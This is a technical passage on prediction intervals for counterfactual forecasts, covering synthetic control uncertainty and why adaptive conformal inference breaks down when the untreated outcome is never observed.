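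Cattaneo, Feng and Titiunik (2021), in *Prediction Intervals for Synthetic Control Methods*, separate the uncertainty in a synthetic control into two parts. The first comes from estimating the weights on the untreated units, and they simulate it with formal guarantees on coverage. The second comes from unobserved shocks to the treated unit after the intervention, and a break in that unit would affect this part. They find the second part harder to quantify without strong assumptions, and recommend a sensitivity analysis. The analyst can increase the assumed spread of the later shocks until the interval includes zero, and report the size of that increase.

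### Why adaptive intervals cannot adapt to a counterfactual

Some conformal methods do cope with breaks in ordinary forecasting. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the interval after every observation. If $\alpha$ is the target miss rate and $\alpha_t$ the rate the method uses on day $t$, the update is

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

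where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the interval missed the outcome and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$ and so widens the next interval. With their settings of $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.005$, one miss lowers it by 0.0045 and one success raises it by 0.0005. When they forecast the volatility of Fannie Mae shares, a version with a fixed $\alpha_t$ failed during the 2008 financial crisis, but the adaptive one kept close to its target.

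The long-run miss rate approaches $\alpha$ whatever process generates the data. After $T$ observations, it differs from $\alpha$ by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

With these settings and a starting value of 0.1, the limit is 0.018 after 10,000 days. After 180 days it is slightly above 1, so the guarantee provides no constraint over a six-month campaign, even for an ordinary forecaster.

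A counterfactual forecaster has a more basic problem, because $\text{err}_t$ requires the untreated outcome. Substituting the observed outcome counts the effect as forecast error. If a campaign's effect is so large that every finite interval misses, $\alpha_t$ falls below zero after 23 days, and the interval then includes every possible value. That interval cannot miss, so $\alpha_t$ rises above zero again about eight days later, and the next finite interval misses. In the long run, about nine intervals in ten are infinite and the rest miss. The method then meets its 10 per cent target, but its intervals give almost no information about the effect.

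Slow feedback is a milder version of the problem that counterfactual outcomes are never observed. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) studies forecasts whose outcomes arrive $\tau$ periods later. The update then splits into $\tau$ separate sequences, each using only one outcome in every $\tau$. In simulations where errors partly carried over from one period to the next, performance depended strongly on how long the delay was relative to the carry-over. Old feedback helps if the conditions that produced it still hold.

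An analyst can still run the adaptive method up to the forecast origin and keep the last $\alpha_t$ for the whole horizon. This accounts for any recent change in the size of the errors, but not for a change after the origin.
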